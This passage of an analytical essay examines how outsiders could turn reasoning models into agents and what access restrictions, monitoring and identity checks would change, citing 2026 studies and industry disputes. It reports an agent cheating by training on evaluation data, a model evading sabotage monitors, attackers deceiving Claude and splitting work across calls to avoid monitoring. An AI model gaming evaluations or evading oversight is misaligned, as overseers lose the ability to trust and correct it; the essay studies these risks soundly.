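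Generating tasks for other kinds of work can be cheap too. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports generating 1,118 practice environments for agents that operate apps on a screen, for a total of $302. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports that generating a candidate task that spans several tools takes about 4,000 tokens. But these methods also depend on automatic checks, so they help little with work that a program can't grade.

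### Copying successful runs

Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt their tasks in the OpenHands scaffold and kept 491 successful runs. They then fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters to reproduce what the stronger models had written at each step. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. In most of their tests, fine-tuning also reduced the share of runs in which the model repeated the same action three times in a row. Such repetition was one of AutoGPT's main problems.

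Yang and colleagues did the same with ten times as many runs, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude succeeded in only 36% of its attempts, so each successful run took almost three attempts on average.

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) found that much of this checking was unnecessary. The team had an open-weight model, GLM-4.5-Air, make a loosely specified change to a project and write a request for that change. The model then tried to reproduce the change from the request alone. Runs that reproduced none of the original lines were as useful for training as runs that reproduced all of them. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model at this stage is mostly learning to find its way around a project and turn an intention into an edit, which a failed run can also teach. They expect correct runs may matter more for stronger models.

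The table compares the projects' results on SWE-bench Verified. Scores are percentages.

| Project | Model trained | Before | After | Runs copied | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0 | 20.6 | 491 | about 200 hours of labour, plus computing |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6.8 | 40.2 | 5,016 | $1,360 for the tasks, plus the runs and training |
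| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 24.4 | 46.6 | 16,000 | about $3,000 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | not reported | 62.4 | about 13,000 | about $1.47 million, including the tasks |

The scores are only roughly comparable, because the projects used different scaffolds and allowed records of different lengths. Still, a small budget can improve a model substantially. Shen and colleagues had already raised their model's score to 33.5% with 400 runs, which cost about $75. The next 13 points cost about $2,900. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports an even larger gain from copying runs, from 22.0% to 64.0%, for a Qwen3 model of similar size.

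With a stronger teacher, Shen and colleagues' model scored 49.5% when records were limited to about 32,000 tokens. This was about the same as Devstral-Small-2, a coding agent whose developer had trained it for this work. When they doubled the limit, their model scored 54.2% and Devstral 59.1%. They had trained their model only on the shorter records, so it fell behind on the longer ones, where agent training should matter most.

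To avoid teaching their models to cheat, Fu and colleagues deleted every run that contained the command `git pull`, which could have let an agent download the official fix instead of writing one.

### Practising with reinforcement learning

A model that learns by copying another model can rarely do much better than that model. Reinforcement learning removes this limit, but it works badly if the model is too weak at the start. In the common method, the model attempts each task several times and training compares the attempts with one another, as DeepSeek did with R1's answers. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare. For $G$ attempts that each succeed with probability $q$, the chance of this is

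$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

If a model solves a task 5% of the time and gets eight attempts, there is a 66% chance that all eight fail and it learns nothing from the task. At a 30% success rate, that chance falls to about 6%. This is one reason to train the model to copy successful runs before starting reinforcement learning.

Another solution is to give partial credit. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) rewarded a run for the share of new checks it passed, so passing 3 of 12 earned 0.25. If the run broke something that had worked before, it earned nothing.

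Shen and colleagues estimate what two earlier projects spent on reinforcement learning for Qwen3-32B, assuming $2 an hour for each H100, a high-end graphics processor (GPU). SkyRL-Agent reached 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified for about $9,200, and DeepSWE-Preview reached 42.2% for about $18,400. These projects are especially relevant to withholding agency because Qwen3-32B is a reasoning model, and DeepSWE-Preview used reinforcement learning alone, without training on a stronger agent's runs. Outsiders raised a downloaded reasoning model's score by about 18 points for less than $20,000 in computing. However, Qwen3-32B already handled tool calls fairly well, so it probably had some agent training to begin with.

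Other projects report costs in the same range:

- *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters in about three days on four GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours.
- *Glasseek* (2026) used about 240 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and 1,536 of reinforcement learning for a search agent with 9 billion parameters.
- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used 256 GPUs for about 16 hours per run, or roughly 4,100 GPU-hours, for a coding agent with 32 billion parameters.

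At $2 an hour, these runs would cost about $600 to $8,200. Developing such an agent costs more, because researchers usually try several things that don't work. For example, *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) puts the cost of fine-tuning a model for one benchmark at $24 to $60, but leaves out discarded development runs.

Skill is probably a bigger obstacle than money for a small group. Reinforcement learning requires thousands of isolated practice environments running during training, and it often goes wrong. Shen and colleagues chose to copy runs instead because they had only three researchers and 32 GPUs. Recent reinforcement-learning papers on coding agents averaged at least 12 authors, and a company or state agency could easily assemble a team that large.

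### Letting an AI agent do the work

An outsider without these skills might ask an AI agent to do the training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by giving agents a small raw model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100. The GPU time cost at most about $30. The agents had to find their own data and choose their own methods, and almost all relied mainly on fine-tuning.

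The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, trained the models to a weighted average of 23.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for the versions trained by the models' own makers. Without any training, the models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few solved examples. Adding examples to the prompt therefore achieved most of the improvement that the agent's training did. But agents were improving quickly, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored only 9.9% about six months earlier.

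Agents did much better on one narrow skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a function-calling test, while Google's own trained version scored 67%. Google had trained its version for many purposes, and the agent could spend all ten hours on this test.

The result is limited evidence about agency, because the function-calling test requires a single correct tool call, and a model can do well on it without being able to recover from a mistake or keep track of a long task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max also cheated on this test by training three of the four raw models on the evaluation data. Rank and colleagues used a language model to detect cheating and gave any flagged run the raw model's score, but they acknowledge that the detector could have missed some cases.

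The other six benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, science and creative writing, and none is a long task with tools either. The study therefore shows that training a model for one narrow target is much easier than making it good in general. Agency may follow the same pattern, but the study did not test that.

### Whether the skills carry over

In August 2026, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested seven models that other groups had fine-tuned to resolve bug reports. They ran each model on four other kinds of coding test. The fine-tuned models did better than the originals in 10 of the 28 comparisons and worse in 18.

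The 32-billion-parameter model from Yang and colleagues, for example, gained 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but lost 7 on a test of repairing a damaged file using an error message. Its score fell even though the file came from a familiar project, Django, a web framework that supplies almost half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

But Shibaev and colleagues ran these tests without an agent loop, giving the model one chance to answer. The results suggest that practice at resolving bug reports doesn't make a model better at programming in general. They don't show whether habits such as checking results and recovering from mistakes would carry over to a different task in a loop.

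Fu and colleagues found that their models also improved on tasks outside the agent loop, with the larger one gaining 12 points on a set of mathematics problems. They attribute this to the planning that software repair requires. But they started with base models, so some of the gain may have come from learning to follow instructions and present answers properly.

Results are more encouraging for outsiders when the model is tested in an agent loop. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) describes training a model on about 10,300 runs from software projects, which raised its score on more general command-line tasks from 47.0% to 50.0%. Mehta and colleagues got larger gains with reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks written by experts. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 64 GPUs, and it improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. Its score on Terminal-Bench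 2.1 rose from 67.4% to 82.0% in a scaffold that was not used in training. On a set of 20 projects that each take many hours, it completed five, up from one before the training.

Surge AI's researchers think the model mostly learned how to finish a job. Before training, its typical failed run on one benchmark already passed 86% of the required tests. After training, it was more careful to implement the whole request and to check that nothing else had broken. Surge AI also made the training tasks, and it reports only one run per benchmark. More importantly, the model, Kimi K2.7 Code, was already a strong coding agent. A model with no agent training would probably fail much earlier in the task, and the same 1,700 tasks might teach it less.

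Fine-tuning can also make an agent dependent on the scaffold it was trained in. *DCAS* (2026) reports that models vary far more between scaffolds after being fine-tuned in just one than before. When Shen and colleagues moved their model to Claude Code, it tried to call a submission tool that didn't exist there. Small differences in formatting could also make it verify the same edit repeatedly.

Reinforcement learning may help agents work in scaffolds they weren't trained in. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a model trained to copy recorded runs produced a valid submission only 17.7% of the time in one unfamiliar scaffold, compared with 83.9% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Outsiders who only want one working agent can keep using the scaffold they trained it in.

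Adding a narrow agent skill is therefore easy when a program can check the results. Broad agency is harder to add and seems to require varied tasks, as DeepSeek also found in its experiment with artificial tool-use tasks, and probably a strong starting model. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that fine-tuning only on agent runs made a model worse at interacting with its environment, so an outsider also needs general training data. None of these projects turned a model without any agent training into a broadly capable agent.

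A narrow skill may still be enough to cause harm. Hacking exercises, for example, come with automatic checks, so an attacker can produce training runs for them the way these projects did for software repair.

### Distillation through an API

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Most of the projects that copied runs did this, and several used teachers whose weights are private. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes collecting 3,321 successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *SWE-Next* (2026) used 3,700 by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. An outsider with API access to a closed agent can therefore transfer some of its skills to an open-weight model.

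Developers have accused competitors of doing this on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI companies had used fraudulent accounts to collect millions of exchanges with Claude, partly to copy its skills in coding and tool use. People outside the companies can't easily tell how much such data improved a particular model, because a developer can also teach these skills with its own tasks and reinforcement learning.

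A developer who withholds agent training from a model avoids supplying outsiders with a teacher of agent skills, but this protects little if they have another suitable teacher. Shen and colleagues got good results using GLM-4.5-Air, which anyone can download, as the teacher. Outsiders could also put the developer's model in a scaffold and train an open model on its successful runs, so the scaffold would only have to work some of the time.

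Distillation is unlikely to produce a student that overtakes a leading closed agent. In Shen and colleagues' work, a student trained on 8,000 runs from Django scored 52.2% on Django tasks against its teacher's 51.2%, a difference within the margin of error. They also found that a teacher's full reasoning matters for the quality of the training data, and closed developers often hide that reasoning.

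### How long a closed model stays ahead

Outsiders can only train models whose weights they have, so their results also depend on how good open-weight models are. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for two open-weight models on cyber tasks.

Suppose that a developer releases a closed reasoning model in January without agent training. If the lag is four months, an open-weight model that reasons equally well will appear in about May. Outsiders can then add agent training to that model, which might take a few more weeks or months. They may not have to, because the makers of open-weight models often train them as agents already, as with Kimi K2.7 Code. The closed developer would have delayed agents of that ability by about half a year.

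The developer could keep a lead by releasing a better closed model every few months, so outsiders might never be able to train the most capable reasoning model. But they would still gain any particular ability before long. An agent that can break into a hospital's network in January will probably still be dangerous in May, unless the hospital has improved its defences by then.

Withholding could also change the lag. Open-weight developers would progress more slowly without closed agents if they learn many of their agent skills from them, but withholding would make little difference if they rely mostly on their own tasks and reinforcement learning. Current estimates of the lag can't show which is the case, because they come from a period when the leading closed developers were all selling agents.

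## What access restrictions would change

With API access, only the step in which the model reads the record and writes a reply happens on the developer's servers. The rest of the tool loop runs on the outsider's computer. The developer can therefore control who sends text to the model, how often, what they may ask and what comes back, but not what they do with a reply. If outsiders have the weights, they can run the model on their computers too, and the developer can no longer control any of this.

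### Removing the tool-calling interface

If a developer removes the tool-calling interface, an outsider's scaffold can still read commands from the model's ordinary text, though less reliably.

Removing the tool-calling interface would probably hurt ordinary customers more than determined ones. A travel company whose chatbot looks up train times would have to write its own code for reading the model's requests, and keep that code working with each new model. The model's developer would also lose information, because a request sent through the interface normally lists the available tools, which shows which customers are running agents and what those agents can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the safety measures for GPT-6 Astra, describes automatic monitoring of all the tool-using work the model does for outside customers. Without the interface, a developer would have to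 work out which conversations belonged to agents before it could monitor them in this way.

### Capping the number of calls

A cap on calls limits how often the loop can repeat. If a task needs $N$ calls, the cap is $c$ calls per account per day and one person has $k$ accounts, the task takes at least

$$\frac{N}{c \times k} \text{ days}$$

A task that needs 200 calls takes four days under a cap of 50 calls per account per day, but a person with four accounts can finish it in one. The cap limits each person to 50 calls a day only if identities are verified and each person can have only one account.

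The table applies the same cap to some of the work described earlier, assuming one account.

| Work | Model calls | Time at 50 calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a failing test in 40 commands | 40 | less than a day |
| An average project in *AGENCYBENCH* | about 90 | two days |
| The 200-call task | 200 | four days |
| Starace's test of one model in the plain loop | about 9,000 | about six months |
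| Fort's search of FreeBSD | at least 35,000 | almost two years |
| MAKER's 20-disk puzzle | at least 3.1 million | about 172 years |

The cap is most effective against huge numbers of small, separate questions, which involve the least agency. It hardly slows a single agent working on one project, and it does little about an agent that runs on an open model and calls the restricted model ten times per task. As models improve and solve problems in fewer steps, they can do more under any fixed cap.

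A four-day wait would ruin a commercial coding agent, because programmers expect a fix within minutes or hours. An attacker who plans to stay hidden in a computer network for weeks might not mind the wait, although the parts of the attack that require a quick reaction would fail.

The same cap would also get in the way of ordinary research. Imagine 100 researchers who never build an agent. On a typical day, 80 of them ask 15 questions each, 15 ask 60 each, and 5 ask 400 each because they are having the model classify scientific abstracts one at a time. Together they ask 4,100 questions. A cap of 50 would cut off 10 questions for each of the 15 moderate users and 350 for each of the 5 heavy ones:

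$$15 \times 10 + 5 \times 350 = 1{,}900$$

With these invented numbers, the cap blocks 46% of the questions, though 80 of the 100 researchers never notice it. Raising the cap to 400 would spare all the researchers, but it would also let the 200-call task finish in a day, so a simple count can't separate the two uses.

A limit on session length restricts how long a single record can grow. Scaffolds already condense long records or keep notes outside them, and MAKER started a new record with every call. The limit would mainly hurt people who want to discuss a long document.

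### Monitoring for automated use

A chatbot user reads each answer before asking another question, but a tool loop sends its next request as soon as a command finishes. Each request repeats everything that came before and adds one new output. In the simplest loop, every request contains the goal, so the developer can see what the agent is for.

A scaffold that divides its work among separate calls reveals less in each one, so a monitor has to connect requests from the same account. The attackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 had a scaffold of this kind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company has given its monitoring systems more context for users it considers high-risk, to catch this sort of misuse.

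OpenAI also has classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop the task. In ChatGPT or Codex, users may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops. A false alarm therefore does more damage to an outsider's scaffold than to OpenAI's own products.

False alarms could be common. Suppose one account in 10,000 runs a harmful loop, and a monitor catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million accounts, it would flag 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. OpenAI warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks that seem unrelated to security. It also reports that the monitoring uses a lot of computing power.

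Recognising a tool loop also doesn't show that it is harmful. Companies pay for API access so that their programs can call the model automatically. A developer that wanted to ban agents would have to distinguish tool loops from other automated uses, such as a program that sorts customers' emails, and then cut off many customers who had done nothing dangerous.

Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

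### Checking identity and purpose

Identity checks reduce the number of people using a model, which weakens the argument that somebody among its many users will build a dangerous agent. They also make the other restrictions work better, because a developer can apply a cap to a person, link that person's requests and keep a banned customer from returning.

Knowing who the customers are also helps establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the company that built the agent and the user could each have prevented this, so each can blame the others. When an anonymous outsider builds the agent,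 there may be nobody to hold responsible except the developer who tried to withhold agency.

Purpose is harder to check than identity. The espionage group told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing, and a human reviewer of an application might have believed the same story. Checks work better when applicants have a verifiable record, such as a history of reporting software flaws. Relying on such records favors established companies and universities over students, independent researchers and people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

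### Screening questions and answers

The guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal would screen the system's own answers as well as the actions of other agents. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of Scientist AI could withhold any prediction that would cause harm if released, such as a forecast that might sway an election. People could also keep the predictor from influencing events through its answers by asking it what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect.

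The imagined world guards against hidden aims in the predictor, but not against a user who wants to turn the predictions into actions, because the user's program can carry out an answer whatever world the question was set in. To stop such a user, the proposal depends on the guardrail detecting dangerous questions and answers.

Many steps in an attack look harmless by themselves. Suppose one in a thousand people who ask how to list the machines on a network is preparing an attack. A guardrail that blocks requests with at least a 1% chance of contributing to harm would let them all through, and one strict enough to stop the attacker would also turn away 999 administrators and students. It helps if the guardrail can also see earlier activity, because the same question is more suspicious after twenty attempts to guess a hospital's passwords.

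Bengio and colleagues also list ways to limit an agent directly, including restricting its knowledge to one field, narrowing the actions it can take and having it plan only a short way ahead. An outsider's loop can undo some of these limits. In MAKER, GPT-4.1 mini chose only one move at a time, yet the whole system made more than a million moves in a row. A loop would have more trouble making up for narrow knowledge, because it can't supply expertise the model lacks unless it can look up the information. But a model that knew only one field would be no use to most people who want a general reasoner.

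### An agent with one subject restricted

OpenAI combined screening with identity checks when it released GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

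OpenAI then released Astra widely as a trained agent and restricted it on only one subject, hacking. The public version can do defensive work such as reviewing code for security problems but won't create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced security features first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its hacking rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

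OpenAI gave safety reasons for these restrictions, and the delay and extra monitoring had real costs. Still, restricting one subject costs a company much less than withholding agency would, because most customers never ask for an exploit but many want a model that can finish a long task. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum Group, finds that competitors Anthropic and Google also put the most cyber-capable versions of their models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1, in separate access tiers.

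This approach directly addresses hacking, where developers know roughly which requests to refuse. It offers less protection against agents that gradually take over decisions or act in ways nobody anticipated. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents built on Astra, to the model's safety documentation.

### Anthropic's limits on outside scaffolds

Contract terms give a developer grounds to close an account or sue, but they don't technically prevent any step of the tool loop. That threat matters to a company with a reputation and assets but not to a criminal using a false name.

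In January 2026, Anthropic blocked outside scaffolds such as OpenCode from using customers' Claude subscriptions (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Subscribers pay a flat rate for a plan designed around human use, but a scaffold can send requests all day. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar gave technical instability as the main reason.

A developer's blog post, *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, reports that in February Anthropic's new terms explicitly limited subscription logins to its own products. Programmers who wanted to use Claude in anything else had to pay for API access by the token. The post also reports that Google blocked some of its own subscribers for a similar practice, while OpenAI extended its subscriptions to OpenCode, OpenHands and another outside tool.

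Anthropic then required subscribers to pay separately for the extra usage if they used outside scaffolds from 4 April, according to an email that a customer posted on Hacker News (*Tell HN*). In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst who relied on OpenClaw every day reported resulting costs of $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days, and considered them unacceptable. Anthropic had cited limited capacity and said it was giving priority to its own products.

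Anthropic cited reliability, capacity and its own products as reasons for the change, not the dangers of agents. Outsiders with API access could still build any scaffold they liked. The change could make agents too expensive for a hobbyist, but a state-backed group could easily afford them.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers run models from several companies as agents. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new ones before then.

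OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It added that Astra gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its models. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic.

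The cutoff would have done little to limit agents. Programmers could have used their own OpenAI API keys to keep running the models for chat and agent tasks in Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* notes that these keys would not have worked with some features, including background agents and automations. That would have removed some of the features that run with the least supervision, but programmers could have used the same models in another scaffold, or another company's models in Cursor.

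OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withdraw, because Cursor competed with Codex and now belonged to a rival. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument".

The cutoff never happened. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, would now offer all the GPT-6 models, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by the two companies had made it possible.

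The South Korean news report *오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회* (송, 2026) says the deal was conditional on stronger defences against distillation. Such defences have commercial value because they stop a competitor from copying a product, and they improve safety by slowing the spread of agent skills to models the developer can't control. But Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that the companies have said almost nothing about how the protections work. It also relays unconfirmed speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public.

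In both disputes, the developers were deciding who could run a trained agent and at what price. Neither case shows what would happen if a developer tried to stop outsiders from turning a reasoning model into an agent.

### Weights that people already have

Keeping a model's weights closed prevents outsiders from training it as an agent themselves, and it makes all the other restrictions possible. But many capable open-weight models are already available, so even perfect access rules would make a difference only for models that are better than those.

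Businesses that an agent deals with can still restrict what it does, whoever made its model. In the cheesecake example, Shavit and colleagues suggest that the airline could have required a human to approve the purchase. A bank could do the same for large transfers, and a company that rents out servers could check who is renting them. These measures apply where a command takes effect, so they work equally well against an open model, a stolen one and an agent sold by its developer.

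Access restrictions also inconvenience honest users, since a shopping agent is less useful to someone who has to approve every purchase. Each bank or website would have to build its own checks, and an agent that works only on its owner's computer, for example to write malicious software, might never encounter them.

### One developer, several or all

Suppose that the leading developer withholds agency from its best model. Each other developer $i$ would produce an equally capable agent $L_i$ months later. The leader's restraint then delays such agents by

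$$D = \min_i L_i$$

where the minimum covers only the developers that still sell agents or publish models that outsiders can turn into agents. If one closed rival is a month behind, a second is three months behind and open-weight developers are four months behind, the leader gains a delay of one month by acting alone. If the nearest rival joins, the delay becomes three months. If the other closed rival also joins, it becomes four months, plus any time outsiders need to add agent training to an open model.

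The lags of the two closed rivals are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The delay depends on the most advanced developer that doesn't take part, so a single holdout close to the leader can cancel most of the benefit. The formula also assumes that customers can easily switch. In 2026, OpenAI welcomed outside scaffolds onto its subscriptions soon after Anthropic excluded them, which suggests that many customers can.

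A developer that acts alone still avoids running a powerful agent of its own inside the company, and it could show competitors and governments whether a model that only reasons can cover its costs. But it would probably lose customers to companies that may be less careful.

Withholding agents would be much more effective if all the closed developers did it, but each would make the most money by selling agents while the others held back. To keep them all from selling, there would probably need to be a law or a binding agreement, and some way to check that everyone complied.

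Compliance with a ban on agent training would be difficult to check. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale and V3.2 scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench Hard, although only V3.2 had agent training. An inspector who saw only test scores might not be able to tell which model had received the forbidden training, and would need the developer's training records. If open-weight developers also took part, the delay could be longer, though people would keep the models they already had and could go on improving them.

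### Whether a delay is worth the lost research

The best argument for a delay is that defenders can use the time to fix flaws. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and OpenAI was reporting them to its maintainers. Once users have installed a fix, a later agent can't exploit that flaw against them. A delay of a few months could therefore permanently reduce what attackers can do with a new model, if defenders have access to it during that time and attackers don't.

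Supporters of restriction can also point out that a developer that wrongly withholds a model can still release it later, but it can't take back weights it has published. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people proceed carefully when a harm would be extremely severe and nobody knows how likely it is. They compare advanced AI with research that makes viruses more dangerous and with proposals to engineer the climate.

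People who favor open research can answer that it also makes AI safer. CAISI could test two of DeepSeek's published models itself, and it found a much smaller difference between them on software repair than DeepSeek had reported. Outsiders can't learn as much about a model they can only reach through a restricted API. Starace's test of one model in one scaffold would have taken six months under the 50-call cap. A restriction meant to limit agents could therefore also stop people from finding out how well it worked. The projects that trained open models as agents would have been impossible without published weights.

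Restrictions also concentrate power. The developer decides which researchers count as legitimate, and it can refuse a critic or a competitor and cite safety as the reason. Its own staff keep full access. A delay may leave some defenders worse off, because a small hospital is less likely than a large software company to get into a limited programme. OpenAI admits that its safeguards can also interrupt defensive work.

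Developers could reduce the harm to research by giving vetted researchers higher caps and letting them study the weights on the developer's own machines. An independent body would be better placed than the developer to decide who qualifies. This would preserve much of the research on how a model behaves, but researchers would still lose the freedom to modify it, share the result and let strangers check the work.

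The case for a delay is strongest for hacking, where defenders have specific flaws to fix and can tell when they have fixed them. Six months might be enough to repair a browser. The case is weaker for the broader worries about agents, because courts, regulators and companies usually need longer than that to settle which decisions an agent may make on its own.
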